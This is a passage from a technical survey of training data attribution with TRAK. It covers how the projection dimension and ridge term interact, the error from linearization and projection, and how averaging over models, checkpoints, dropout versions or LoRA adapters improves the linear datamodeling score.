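For $q$ targets, let $k$ be at least a constant times $(r + \log(q/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the leakage for each target is at most

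$$\varepsilon\, \|g\|\, \|g'_\perp\| \left( \frac{1}{\lambda} + \frac{2\mu_1}{\lambda^2} \right),$$

where $\mu_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$. Extra targets are cheap, because going from one to 10,000 adds only about 9 to a sum that also contains $r$. The rank, however, is back in the requirement. The guarantee based on the effective dimension covers gradients in the training span, while most people want to explain new examples. In the experiments the effect of leakage shrank quickly as $k$ grew, so the bound is probably pessimistic, but the theory does not yet explain why a $k$ far below the rank should suffice for unseen targets.

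### Why a larger projection made TRAK worse

On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues found that TRAK's linear datamodeling score (LDS) rose with the projection dimension $k$ up to a point and then fell. The peak came at a larger $k$ when they averaged over more models. They suggested that projecting to fewer dimensions has a regularizing effect, as in "compressed linear regression", where a regression on projected inputs can predict better than one on the original inputs.

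Wang and colleagues traced the fall to the missing ridge term in a broader study of how settings affect attribution methods. They tested TracIn, TRAK, LoGra and three implementations of influence functions on three tasks: a fully connected network on handwritten digits, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, and GPT-2 on WikiText-2. In each experiment they varied one or two settings over a grid, held the others at their defaults, and computed the LDS from 50 retrained models. For TRAK, they averaged over ten models and used defaults of $\lambda = 0$ and $k = 512$ (2,048 for GPT-2).

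TRAK's LDS depended more on the ridge term $\lambda$ as the projection dimension $k$ grew. At $k = 8{,}192$ TRAK did badly with a small $\lambda$, but with a well-chosen $\lambda$ the larger projections gave the best scores. LoGra also became more sensitive to $\lambda$ as $k$ grew. $\lambda$ also mattered for influence functions computed without projection, using an iterative solver, where raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS.

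The number of training examples explains much of this. Suppose that the projected gradients of 10,000 examples were pure noise of equal size in every direction. The largest eigenvalue of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ would then be about 3.7 times the smallest for $k = 1{,}000$ and about 320 times the smallest for $k = 8{,}000$, according to random matrix theory. Real gradients are far less even. Hu and colleagues took their tasks from the same software library as Wang and colleagues and had 5,000 training examples in each. If the digit and CIFAR-2 tasks were the same size in both papers, the matrix had no inverse at $k = 8{,}192$ without a ridge term.

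So Park and colleagues' guess was at least partly right, since a small $k$ does regularize. It does so crudely, because a random projection mixes strong and weak directions, while a ridge term acts mainly on the weak ones. The shift of the peak also makes sense, because TRAK draws a new projection for each model, and averaging over more models cancels more of the noise that a large $k$ lets through.

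### Choosing the ridge term without retraining

Trying several values of $\lambda$ takes little time because they can all use the same eigendecomposition of $\Phi^\top\Phi$. The ridge term shifts the eigenvalues without changing the eigenvectors. Judging the results by LDS takes much longer, since it requires dozens or hundreds of retrained models.

Wang and colleagues propose a substitute. They start from influence functions with the empirical Fisher matrix and replace the rank correlation in the LDS with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation over all subsets of a given size. The result is a smooth function of $\lambda$. Under assumptions that they admit do not always strictly hold, it rises as $\lambda$ increases from zero. It keeps rising as long as a certain measure of agreement between the scores and the retrained models exceeds

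$$\xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}}, \qquad t_j = \nabla f(z)^\top (F + \lambda I)^{-j} F\, \nabla f(z).$$

Only the measure of agreement requires retraining, since $\xi$ is computed from the one trained model, using projected gradients if the method uses a projection. $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1. It is low when the eigenvalues vary widely and $\lambda$ is too small to even them out, and it approaches 1 when $\lambda$ is larger than all of them.

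The procedure is to compute $\xi$ for a set of targets, average it, and pick the $\lambda$ for which the average is closest to 0.5. This threshold comes from experience rather than theory. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, because $\xi$ climbs steeply in that range.

For the made-up spectrum above, suppose the target gradient's squared component along each eigenvector equals the eigenvalue, as it does on average for training gradients. Then $\xi$ is 0.20 at $\lambda = 0.01$, 0.42 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.77 at $\lambda = 1$. Of these three candidates, the rule picks $\lambda = 0.1$, where the effective dimension is 2.5.

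Wang and colleagues tested the rule in six settings:

- logistic regression on handwritten digits, with $k = 512$ and with no projection
- a fully connected network on the same digits, with $k = 512$ and $k = 4{,}096$
- a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, with $k = 4{,}096$
- a transformer trained on piano music, with $k = 4{,}096$

The chosen $\lambda$ generally gave a much higher LDS than $\lambda = 0$, and in many cases came close to the best value on the curve. This held for both TRAK and the Fisher-based influence function from the derivation. None of the fixed eigenvalue quantiles tested for comparison, from the 10% to the 90% point, worked well as $\lambda$ across the settings.

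$\xi$ does not depend on how much data the subsets leave out, so the rule gives the same ridge term whether someone plans to remove ten images or half the dataset. The tests all used the LDS, so they do not show whether the same $\lambda$ is best for single examples.

Values of $\lambda$ do not transfer between papers without conversion. The theory above applies the ridge term to an average over examples and scales the projection by $1/\sqrt{k}$. TRAK's $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is a sum, and its published algorithm draws projection entries with variance 1, so $\lambda$ must be $nk$ times as large to have the same effect. With 5,000 examples and $k = 4{,}096$, a ridge term of 0.01 becomes about 205,000. Doubling $k$ in code that follows TRAK's algorithm without changing $\lambda$ therefore halves the regularization. LoGra avoids the problem by setting its ridge term to a tenth of the average eigenvalue.

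### A test on a music model

In *ARIA*, Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) applied TRAK to a model that generates music in three stages (semantic, coarse and fine), each of which predicts more detailed sound than the last. They cut the 67,219 training tracks into short segments. The retraining that an LDS requires was impractical, so they measured how similar the 300 highest-scoring tracks for each generated piece were to one another in harmony, rhythm and timbre. They expressed each result as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for random groups of 300 tracks.

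For harmony in the fine stage, $\lambda = 0$ gave −5.52 with $k = 2{,}048$ and −5.70 with $k = 4{,}096$, so doubling $k$ changed very little. These negative values mean that the tracks TRAK ranked highest were much less alike than tracks picked at random. Adding even a small ridge term reversed the result. Every positive $\lambda$ tested, from 0.01 to 100, gave between +1.25 and +1.31, though 30 and 100 were tested only at the larger $k$.

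The other two stages did not behave this way. At $k = 4{,}096$, the semantic stage's harmony figure was −2.95 without a ridge term, −3.63 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and −2.95 again at $\lambda = 100$. The coarse stage's timbre figure also returned to about where it started, going from −9.07 to −7.58 to −9.08. These returns are hard to explain, because a very large ridge term pushes the scores towards plain inner products, while TRAK's scores are furthest from plain inner products at $\lambda = 0$. Similarity among the top tracks also doesn't prove that they influenced the output. The test is a good reason to try a positive $\lambda$, but it provides only weak evidence about how large $\lambda$ should be.

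### Choosing both settings

Hu and colleagues recommend a procedure in two stages:

1. With a large $k$, try a range of ridge terms on a small validation set and keep the value $\lambda^*$ that does best on the measure that matters for the application.
2. Hold $\lambda^*$ fixed and raise $k$ until it is at least $C$ times the effective dimension at $\lambda^*$. In their experiments a $C$ between 10 and 100 was enough to approach the best LDS.

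An effective dimension of 40 would thus require $k$ between 400 and 4,000, which is 10 to 100 times as large. At the upper end of this range, the saving can disappear. With 5,000 training examples, the rank is at most 5,000, so 100 times the effective dimension is below that limit only if the effective dimension is under 50.

Using the LDS as the measure in the first stage still requires retrained models. If none are available, the $\xi$ rule could replace the LDS. For dense projections with independent entries, the second stage can reuse the projected gradients, because the first 1,000 coordinates of a projection to 4,000 dimensions are a valid random projection once rescaled.

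The order of the two stages matters because choosing $\lambda$ to make the projected scores match the unprojected ones would favour a very large value. Strong regularization makes the scores insensitive to projection. In the extreme they become plain inner products, which projection approximately preserves by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma but which predict retraining poorly. Hu and colleagues found that an intermediate $\lambda$ typically gave the best LDS. They also point to evidence in *Better Training Data Attribution* that the flat directions, which a ridge term makes safe to discard, may matter for predicting the effects of retraining, so scores that closely match the regularized influence can still estimate the real effect poorly.

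Some bad settings can be detected without retraining. The simplest test is to compute the scores twice from the same trained model, using two independent projections. If the rankings of the training examples differ substantially, $k$ is too small for that ridge term, and raising either setting can help. An effective dimension close to $k$ in the projected matrix points to the same problem. If the rankings barely differ from those of plain inner products, $\lambda$ is so large that the inverse has almost no effect. When retrained models are available, an LDS that falls as $k$ rises strongly suggests that the ridge term is too small.

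Another warning sign is that a method ranks the training data almost identically for every target. Han and colleagues measure this by the average absolute correlation between the scores for different targets. On a piano-music model for which the LDS was known, the average was 0.022 for TRAK and between 0.106 and 0.129 for three methods that do not invert a matrix. This ordered the four methods the same way as the LDS. Han and colleagues report the same agreement for all four of their diagnostics, but in their own results it holds for only two. In the coarse stage of the larger music model, TRAK's average correlation was 0.991 even with a ridge term of 0.01, so the scores had almost nothing to do with the target piece.

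## Measuring the error that each step adds

TRAK linearizes the network, applies the leave-one-out formula and projects the gradients, and each step moves its scores away from the true leave-one-out influence. Tong and colleagues bound the three errors separately. In their analysis, linearizing the network distorts the scores, and the leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. Projection shrinks the scores and can make influential examples hard to distinguish from the rest if the projection dimension $k$ is too small.

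### The setting and the two cases

The analysis covers models with fewer parameters than training examples ($d < n$) that reach a unique minimum. The output must vary smoothly with the parameters, and the Hessian must be well conditioned, meaning that its largest eigenvalue is not many times its smallest. The loss must also have some minimum curvature on every training example. For a classifier that curvature is $p(1-p)$, so the theory does not cover networks that fit their training data with near certainty. Tong and colleagues check their assumptions for standard regression models and for a network with one hidden layer, though they verify one condition only for a network without a non-linear activation.

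The comparison is between two extremes, a related case in which the target is the training example itself and an unrelated case in which the target is independent of all the training data. A useful method should give much larger scores in the related case.

The results depend on $\theta^*$, the parameters of the process that generated the data. If its entries stay about the same size, $\|\theta^*\|^2$ grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the sizes are:

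| | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | $\|\theta^*\|^2 / n$ | $\|\theta^*\| / n$ |
| Error from linearizing, at most | $\|\theta^*\|^2 / n$ | $\|\theta^*\| / n$ |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula, at most | $\|\theta^*\|^2 / n^{1.5}$ | $\|\theta^*\| / n^{1.5}$ |
| Score after projection | $(k/d)\, \|\theta^*\|^2 / n$ | $\sqrt{k/d}\; \|\theta^*\| / n$ |

Before any approximation, then, related influences are about $\|\theta^*\|$ times as large as unrelated ones.

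### Linearization and the leave-one-out formula

The linearization error can be as large as the influence itself, and more data does not make it relatively smaller, because both shrink as $1/n$. The proof alone is weak evidence that the error is this large, because it bounds the error by the sum of the sizes of the true and linearized influences, and that bound would hold for almost any two quantities of those sizes. Simulations of a three-class problem give stronger evidence, since the error scaled in the same way as the influence. The true and linearized influences still had a correlation above 0.95, so the linear model mostly got the sizes wrong while keeping large influences large.

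These simulations draw labels at random from the model's probabilities, so the fitted model's predictions remain uncertain for many examples. This uncertainty tends to make the linearization error larger than in a network that fits its data closely.

The leave-one-out formula is far more accurate. In theory, its error is smaller than the influence by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, or roughly 220 for 50,000 examples, and in the simulations the error was even smaller. Rubinstein and Hopkins explain that the remaining error comes from the Hessian changing as the parameters move.

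### Why projection narrows the gap

The two shrinkage rates have a geometric explanation, which is simplest when the Hessian is a multiple of the identity. The related score is then proportional to the squared length of the gradient's projection onto a random $k$-dimensional subspace. On average, the projection keeps a fraction $k/d$ of the gradient's squared length. The unrelated score is the inner product of this projection with an independent gradient. It is proportional to the projection's length, not its square, so it shrinks only by a factor of $\sqrt{k/d}$.

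At $k/d = 0.25$, related scores fall to a quarter of their size and unrelated ones to a half, so the gap between them halves. At $k/d = 0.01$, related scores fall to a hundredth and unrelated ones to a tenth, and the gap is ten times narrower. If related influences started out ten times as large as unrelated ones, nothing now separates them. The general condition for keeping the two apart is

$$k \gg \frac{d}{\|\theta^*\|^2}.$$

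The three-class simulation had $d = 200$ and $\|\theta^*\|^2 = 100$. Tong and colleagues divided the 5% quantile of the related scores by the 95% quantile of the unrelated ones. A ratio above 1 means that at least 95% of the related scores exceed at least 95% of the unrelated scores. The last column multiplies the linearized ratio by $\sqrt{k/d}$, as the theory suggests:

| Stage | Measured ratio | Predicted ratio |
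|---|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 | |
| After linearization | 1.49 | |
| After projection, $k = 0.75d$ | 1.42 | 1.29 |
| After projection, $k = 0.25d$ | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| After projection, $k = 0.1d$ | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The prediction is roughly right, given that it ignores all constants. The condition on $k$ is less useful for choosing a value of $k$, because the two groups already overlapped at $k = 50$ even though $d/\|\theta^*\|^2$ is only 2 here.

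Real targets usually fall between the two extremes. For normally distributed inputs, Tong and colleagues sketch an argument that if the target's input has correlation $\alpha$ with a training input, the linearized influence is about $\alpha$ times its value in the related case. With $\|\theta^*\| = 10$, a training example would then need a correlation above roughly 0.1 to stand out from unrelated ones. Projection at $k/d = 0.25$ raises this threshold to 0.2, and at $k/d = 0.01$ even an exact copy of the target would barely stand out.

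### Separation without exact rankings

The title of the paper's first version, from February 2026, claimed that TRAK preserves rankings. The current version claims that TRAK keeps strong influences separate from weak ones but does not preserve their exact order.

A check on CIFAR-10 in the appendix supports the change. Tong and colleagues reduced each image to 200 features and trained a ten-class logistic regression with 1,800 parameters, small enough to retrain after each removal. It classified 38.7% of the test images correctly. They computed the true influence of 100 training images on 100 test images, then measured what fraction of the most helpful training images each approximation found:

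| Approximation | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearized | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Leave-one-out formula | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Projected, $k = 1{,}350$ | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Projected, $k = 900$ | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Projected, $k = 450$ | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

With only 100 candidates, random guessing would score 0.01, 0.10 and 0.50, so the 0.26 in the first column is far better than chance, but the 0.59 in the last is a poor result. The exact order was lost much sooner. Even without projection, the linearized scores ranked the top five correctly for only 6 of the 100 test images, and the top ten for none.

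This is a harder test than the separation that the theory guarantees. The test images are independent of the training set, so most of the influences being ranked are weak. Separation is enough for a user who wants a short list of candidates to inspect, but someone who pays data owners according to their rank also needs the correct order.

### Networks with more parameters than examples

The theory does not cover large networks. TRAK's original experiment with BERT projected gradients over roughly $10^8$ parameters down to 4,000 dimensions, so $k/d$ was about 0.00004. If the scaling applied here, it would shrink the gap about 160-fold, yet the scores predicted the results of retraining fairly well.

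Part of the answer is that, for gradients inside the span of the training gradients, $k$ should be compared with the span's dimension $r$ rather than with $d$. Without a ridge term, a Gaussian projection acts on the span exactly as it would on an $r$-dimensional space, and $r$ is close to $n$ in such networks. The BERT experiment had 50,000 training examples, so $k/r$ is about 0.08 and the gap narrows about 3.5-fold instead of 160-fold. This estimate ignores the leakage that Hu and colleagues describe for new targets.

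Poor conditioning can soften the shrinkage further. If the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is $\kappa$ times its smallest, the appendix bounds the factor by which projection multiplies a related score:

$$\frac{k}{\kappa d} \;\lesssim\; \text{factor} \;\lesssim\; \min\Big(\frac{\kappa k}{d},\, 1\Big).$$

For $\kappa$ near 1 this is close to $k/d$. For $k/d = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 100$, it allows anything from 0.0001 to 1. Eigenvalues in real networks fall off steeply, and a projection with $k$ well above the number of strong directions keeps influence along those directions nearly intact. (The effective dimension makes the same idea precise when there is a ridge term.)

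For $d > n$, Tong and colleagues outline a version of their analysis that adds a ridge penalty to the training loss, which makes the Hessian invertible. They expect the $k/d$ and $\sqrt{k/d}$ scaling to hold, provided the Hessian is well conditioned. With more parameters than examples, the smallest eigenvalue comes entirely from the penalty, so good conditioning requires a penalty comparable to the largest eigenvalue. Scores computed with a penalty that strong are close to plain inner products.

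The outline also differs from common practice by projecting the ridge penalty along with the rest of the Hessian, which puts a multiple of $PP^\top$ into the small matrix. Implementations usually add $\lambda I$ after projecting. When the ridge term dominates, projecting the penalty shrinks an example's score for itself by a factor of $k/d$. Adding $\lambda I$ afterwards gives $\|P g\|^2/\lambda$, which is about $\|g\|^2/\lambda$ if the entries of $P$ have variance $1/k$, so the score hardly shrinks. The $k/d$ warning therefore may not apply to a TRAK implementation with an ordinary ridge term, although a small $k$ still adds noise.

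Real networks also have errors that the three-way split excludes by assumption. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question? (2022)* divides the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three of them dominated in every network tested:

- The warm-start gap arises because influence functions describe fine-tuning from the final parameters, while retraining starts from scratch.
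- The proximity gap comes from the ridge term, which holds the parameters near their trained values.
- The non-convergence gap arises because training stops before the gradient reaches zero.

Linearization error was not among the three. This does not contradict Tong and colleagues, because the term has two meanings. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey that defines all five parts, defines it as the error of a first-order approximation to deleting an example. In TRAK, linearization replaces the network itself with a linear approximation, which also changes the Hessian.

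### Repeating the comparison on a small model

The comparison takes little enough compute that one can run it before applying TRAK to a larger model of the same kind. Tong and colleagues report that each of their experiments took no more than about an hour on standard hardware. A good starting point is a multi-class logistic regression on fixed features, with a few thousand parameters and many more examples.

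1. Train on all the data until the total gradient is practically zero. Record the margin of 100 test examples and of 100 randomly chosen training examples.
2. Remove one of those training examples, retrain to convergence and record the margins again. Repeat for all 100. The differences are the true influences, and each retraining serves every target.
3. Compute the margin gradients at $\hat\theta$, build the linearized model with its offsets $b_i$, and refit it after each of the same 100 removals. This isolates the linearization error.
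4. Apply the leave-one-out formula to the full gradients, with the weights and the leverage correction. Comparing the results with step 3 isolates the error of the formula.
5. Project the gradients and apply the formula again, for $k$ between $0.1d$ and $0.75d$ and with several random projections at each $k$. Comparing the results with step 4 isolates the projection error.
6. Compute the simplified TRAK scores at the same values of $k$. The theory does not cover them, so their difference from step 5 needs its own measurement.

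Every step must use the same sign convention. If the training loss includes weight decay, the refits in step 3 and the matrices in steps 4 and 5 must include it too.

At each stage, it helps to record the slope against the true influence, the rank correlation, the overlap among the top ten, and the ratio of quantiles from the simulation. For the ratio, the related scores are each of the 100 training examples' score for itself, and the unrelated scores are their scores for the test examples. If the ratio drops below 1 only after projection, $k$ is the first thing to change.

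Two checks catch most coding errors. Refitting the linearized model on all the data should return $\hat\theta$. For a two-class logistic regression, steps 2 and 3 should agree to within the solver's precision, because that model is already linear.

A small neural network needs more care because changing the random seed can change its outputs more than removing an example does. Starting both the full-data run and the leave-one-out run from $\hat\theta$, with the same batch order, removes most of that noise but also hides the warm-start gap. Measuring that gap requires some retraining from scratch, using enough seeds to average out the noise and preferably removing examples in groups.

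## Choosing how many models and checkpoints to average

A score computed from one network reflects both the effect of the data and the randomness of that training run. Averaging over several networks removes much of the randomness, and few other choices matter as much. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues measured a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.096 for TRAK with one model and about 0.5 with 100.

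### What averaging removes

Two networks trained on the same data differ because they start from different random parameters and see the examples in a different order. No training example explains that difference. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make this precise. Let $f(S)$ be the output of a network trained on dataset $S$ with a random seed, and let $\hat f(S)$ be an attribution method's prediction of it. The expected squared error over seeds is

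$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(S) - f(S))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(S) - \mathbb{E}[f(S)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(S)].$$

The second term is the same for every attribution method, so the best possible prediction is the average output over seeds. One network's scores give only a noisy estimate of the scores that would predict that average. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed. One example scored high in a run where it appeared early but much lower in a run where it appeared later.

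A simple noise model fits the measured gains well. Suppose that each network's scores are a common signal plus independent noise with $v$ times the signal's variance. Averaging over $M$ networks divides the noise variance by $M$, so the LDS should be roughly

$$\text{LDS}_M = \frac{\text{LDS}_\infty}{\sqrt{1 + v/M}}.$$

Fitting this formula to Park and colleagues' CIFAR-2 results for one model (0.096) and 100 models (0.516) gives $v \approx 39$ and a limit of 0.61. The formula then predicts 0.205 for five models, and they measured 0.203. While noise dominates, the LDS grows with the square root of $M$, so quadrupling the number of models doubles it. Going from 100 to 400 models, however, would add only about 0.07.

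### The averaged formula

TRAK trains $M$ networks, draws a new random projection for each, and combines them as

$$\tau_i(z) = \Big( \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^M (1 - p_{m,i}) \Big) \Big( \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^M \phi_m(z)^\top (\Phi_m^\top \Phi_m)^{-1} \phi_{m,i} \Big),$$

where the subscript $m$ marks quantities computed from network $m$. Code therefore has to keep two running averages and multiply them at the end. Computing finished scores for each network and averaging those gave an LDS of 0.416 on CIFAR-2, against 0.499 for the formula above.

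Park and colleagues give numerical stability as the main reason for averaging the factors separately. Suppose one network gives a training image's correct label a probability of 0.999, so its first factor is 0.001, and its second factor is 10. Another network gives the label a probability of 0.5, so its first factor is 0.5, and its second factor is 2. Averaging the finished scores gives $(0.01 + 1)/2 \approx 0.5$, nearly all of it from the second network. Averaging the factors separately gives $0.25 \times 6 \approx 1.5$, and both networks contribute. The difference matters more when each network trains on only part of the data, because the networks that trained on an image are usually the most confident about it, and averaging finished scores gives them almost no weight.

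Averaging the kernels first does much worse. When Park and colleagues averaged the networks' matrices of inner products between examples, extracted new features from the result and applied the usual formula once, the LDS fell to 0.120. They conclude that an ensemble of kernel predictors approximates the network better than a single predictor with an averaged kernel. The lack of regularization may also have contributed. A kernel matrix built from projected gradients of length 2,000 has rank at most 2,000, but the average of five such matrices can have rank 10,000, the number of images in CIFAR-2. Without a ridge term, averaging would then undo the regularizing effect of the projection.

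### Training each model on half the data

Each network in the average trains on a different random half of the training set. The aim is to approximate a quantity that researchers otherwise estimate by training thousands of models:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(z; \hat\theta(S')) \mid i \in S'\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(z; \hat\theta(S')) \mid i \notin S'\big],$$

where $S'$ is a random half of the data. This is roughly the leave-one-out influence of example $i$, averaged over many possible datasets instead of measured on the full one.

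Duplicates illustrate the difference. On the full training set, each of two copies of a photograph can have zero influence, even though removing both would have an effect. In a random half that contains one copy, the other is missing about half the time, so each copy gets about half the credit. TRAK probably captures only part of this benefit, because its matrix $\Phi_m^\top \Phi_m$ includes both copies even if network $m$ trained on only one. Strictly, the leave-one-out formula applies only to examples that the network trained on, but Park and colleagues found that scoring all examples with every network worked marginally better.

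Training sets with half the data are also the same size as the subsets in the LDS test, which could have inflated the method's results. The same scores were still predictive, though less so, on subsets with 75% of the data.

### Soft-thresholding

The last step shrinks each averaged score towards zero by a threshold $t$:

$$\tau_i \;\to\; \mathrm{sign}(\tau_i)\, \max(|\tau_i| - t,\; 0).$$

It helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two-class tasks, CIFAR-2 and QNLI. Park and colleagues suggest that with more classes, each prediction depends on fewer training examples, so more of the small scores are noise.

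"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" chooses the threshold $t$ separately for each target, so that every target keeps the same number of nonzero scores. For ImageNet, the paper sets that number to 1,000 without tuning, because a class has about 1,300 training images. For CIFAR-10, it tries several numbers and keeps the one with the best LDS on the models already trained for TRAK, provided there are at least 20 models. This needs no extra training, since those models were trained on different random halves of the training set. Checkpoints from one run, or models all trained on the full dataset, can't be used this way, so someone who has only those would need to retrain on subsets to tune the threshold.

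The weak effects that thresholding removes can add up. With $t = 0.002$, thresholding keeps 98% of the combined score of ten images that score 0.1 each. It removes the entire combined score of ten thousand images that score 0.001 each, even though that total is ten times as large. The scores before thresholding are therefore safer for questions about a whole data source.

### What a larger ensemble costs

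The total computing time is

$$M \times (\text{training time} + \text{gradient time}),$$

where the gradient time covers computing and projecting the gradients of all training and target examples for one network. Datamodels avoid the gradient time but need far more networks. Park and colleagues' timings on one A100 graphics processor work out at about 1 minute per model for CIFAR-10, 29 minutes for ImageNet and 64 minutes for QNLI. A day of computing would thus pay for 49 ImageNet models or 22 QNLI models.

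Several checkpoints from one run can stand in for separately trained models. With $R$ runs and $C$ checkpoints from each, the cost is $R \times (\text{training time} + C \times \text{gradient time})$. Suppose that training takes 10 hours, gradients take 2 hours and the budget is 60 hours. All of these plans use it up exactly:

| Runs | Checkpoints per run | Checkpoints in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
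| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |

### How well checkpoints replace separate runs

On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues held the total at 100 checkpoints, projected gradients to length 4,000 and varied the number of runs that supplied them:

| Independent runs | LDS |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.329 |
| 6 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 0.355 |

Using five runs kept 93% of the score with a twentieth of the training, but computing the gradients took just as long. Taking all the checkpoints from a single run works less well. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, tested TRAK on a small network for handwritten digits. Going from one to five checkpoints of the same run raised the LDS from 0.122 to 0.188, while three independent models reached 0.217 and five reached 0.275. In the 60-hour example, these results favour two or three runs with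 several checkpoints each over a single run with 25.

Stopping every run early is another way to save. With two more stopping points filled in, Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for networks stopped early are:

| Epochs of training | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDS | 0.100 | 0.204 | 0.265 | 0.293 | 0.308 |

Training each model for 15 epochs gave 95% of the score from full training with 60% of the training. Much shorter runs lower the score too much for averaging to make up the difference, even with 100 models.

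Later checkpoints are not always better. In their study of hyperparameters, Wang and colleagues found settings where the LDS fell as training went on. Epoch 5 was best for a fully connected network on handwritten digits but a poor choice for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2. They do not establish the cause, but one possibility is that the model learns an easy task within a few epochs, after which the factors $1-p_i$ shrink towards zero and carry little information about which examples mattered. It is therefore worth saving checkpoints from the second half of training, not just the last one.

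### Cheaper ensembles with dropout and LoRA

Deng and colleagues argue that ensemble members do not need to be trained independently. Their first method uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and is normally used only during training. They leave it on while computing TRAK scores, so one trained network can yield any number of slightly different networks. With 5,000 training examples, five trained networks with dropout scored higher than 25 without it on digits and on CIFAR-2, cutting training by 80%. For a transformer that generates piano music, one network with dropout scored higher than ten without it.

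Each dropout version also gets its own random projection, and an ablation on the digits shows that this accounts for much of the gain:

| | 1 trained model | 3 trained models | 5 trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.275 |
| 25 projections per model, no dropout | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.413 |
| 25 dropout versions per model | 0.316 | 0.458 | 0.502 |

With five models, new projections alone provide about 60% of the improvement. They also take less compute than dropout, because all 25 projections can reuse the same gradients, while each dropout version needs its own. The projections had length 2,048, not far below the number of training examples, and TRAK without a ridge term tends to be unstable when the two are close. A tuned ridge term might therefore have achieved some of the same gain.

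Dropout reduces training time but not the time spent computing gradients. In the 60-hour example, one run with 25 dropout versions takes as long as five separate runs. For TRAK, Deng and colleagues reduce the gradient time by using the dropout versions only for the probabilities $p_i$ and taking the gradients from the original network. This cut the time after training by around half with a comparable LDS, though it used more memory.

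Their second method uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a network and trains small added matrices called adapters. They trained the music transformer on all the data for 10 epochs, then trained several adapters for 10 more epochs, each on a random half of the data. One base model with three adapters matched five independent models, with 78% less training time, 61% less time for computing scores and 80% fewer parameters to store. They tested LoRA only on this model, which has just 13 million parameters, so the savings for large language models are still uncertain.

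### When the question is about one particular model

An average over seeds describes the training procedure. A developer can use it to predict what would probably happen if they trained again without certain data, but it may not correctly explain why the model already in use gave a particular answer.

Averaging TRAK scores over models captures only the average effect of a training example. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how removing an example changes that distribution. In a small regression problem, removing one data point hardly moved the average prediction but made predictions vary far more between runs. Such a point would look unimportant in averaged TRAK scores.

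*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) points out that what one can explain depends on the available access. With access to the training algorithm, one can study the algorithm itself, and with saved checkpoints, one can study a single run. With only the final model, one can measure how sensitive the model is to an example now, but not what the example contributed. Wei, Padhi and colleagues measure this sensitivity by training the model further with and without the example and averaging the difference in output over 100 random data orders. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first 10 to 20 orders.

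TRAK with one model approximated these sensitivities poorly. Plain inner products of gradients did best after a little further training, but their accuracy fell as training continued. Influence functions that used iterative solvers were steadier but never as accurate as the inner products at their best. All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tabular data. Wei and colleagues note that their test differs from the LDS and that TRAK depends heavily on averaging. Their version of TRAK also had no ridge term.

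Someone who can repeat the original run exactly can make much better predictions. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed and the data order, so that the output depends only on the data, and differentiate through the entire training process with respect to each example's weight. This gives the exact influence function for that run. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, the predictions reached an LDS of 0.96, against about 0.25 for existing methods. The comparison disadvantages TRAK, because its averaged scores cannot predict effects specific to one seed. The new method's accuracy also fell as they removed more data.

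For each target, this method takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. TRAK took 20 to 100 times longer than this method for a single CIFAR-10 target, but its running time hardly grows with the number of targets, so it becomes faster at between 20 and 100 targets. This method also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, which can require changes to the standard recipe.

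*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, from September 2026, reduces the cost for many targets. One pass back through training can return any weighted combination of the targets' influences. Its SPELL algorithm chooses a few informative combinations and estimates each target's influences from them. With 500 targets and 1% of the data removed, the LDS was:

| Passes through training | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Language model fine-tuned on short stories |
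|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.335 | 0.393 |
| 100 | 0.454 | 0.545 |
| 500 (one per target) | 0.909 | 0.995 |

Using a tenth of the passes retains well under half of the accuracy. If only a few targets matter, it makes more sense to run a separate pass for each.

### Choosing by budget

| Resources | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| One finished model and no further training | Several random projections of the same gradients, a tuned ridge term, and dropout if the network has it |
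| One run with saved checkpoints | Three to five later checkpoints, with dropout versions of each |
| Three to ten runs | A random half of the data for each run, several later checkpoints from each, no thresholding |
| Twenty runs or more | The same with fewer checkpoints per run, plus a tuned threshold if there are many classes |
| A base model too expensive to retrain | Three or more LoRA adapters, each trained on a random half of the fine-tuning data |
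| A few targets and a run that can be repeated exactly | Differentiation through training |

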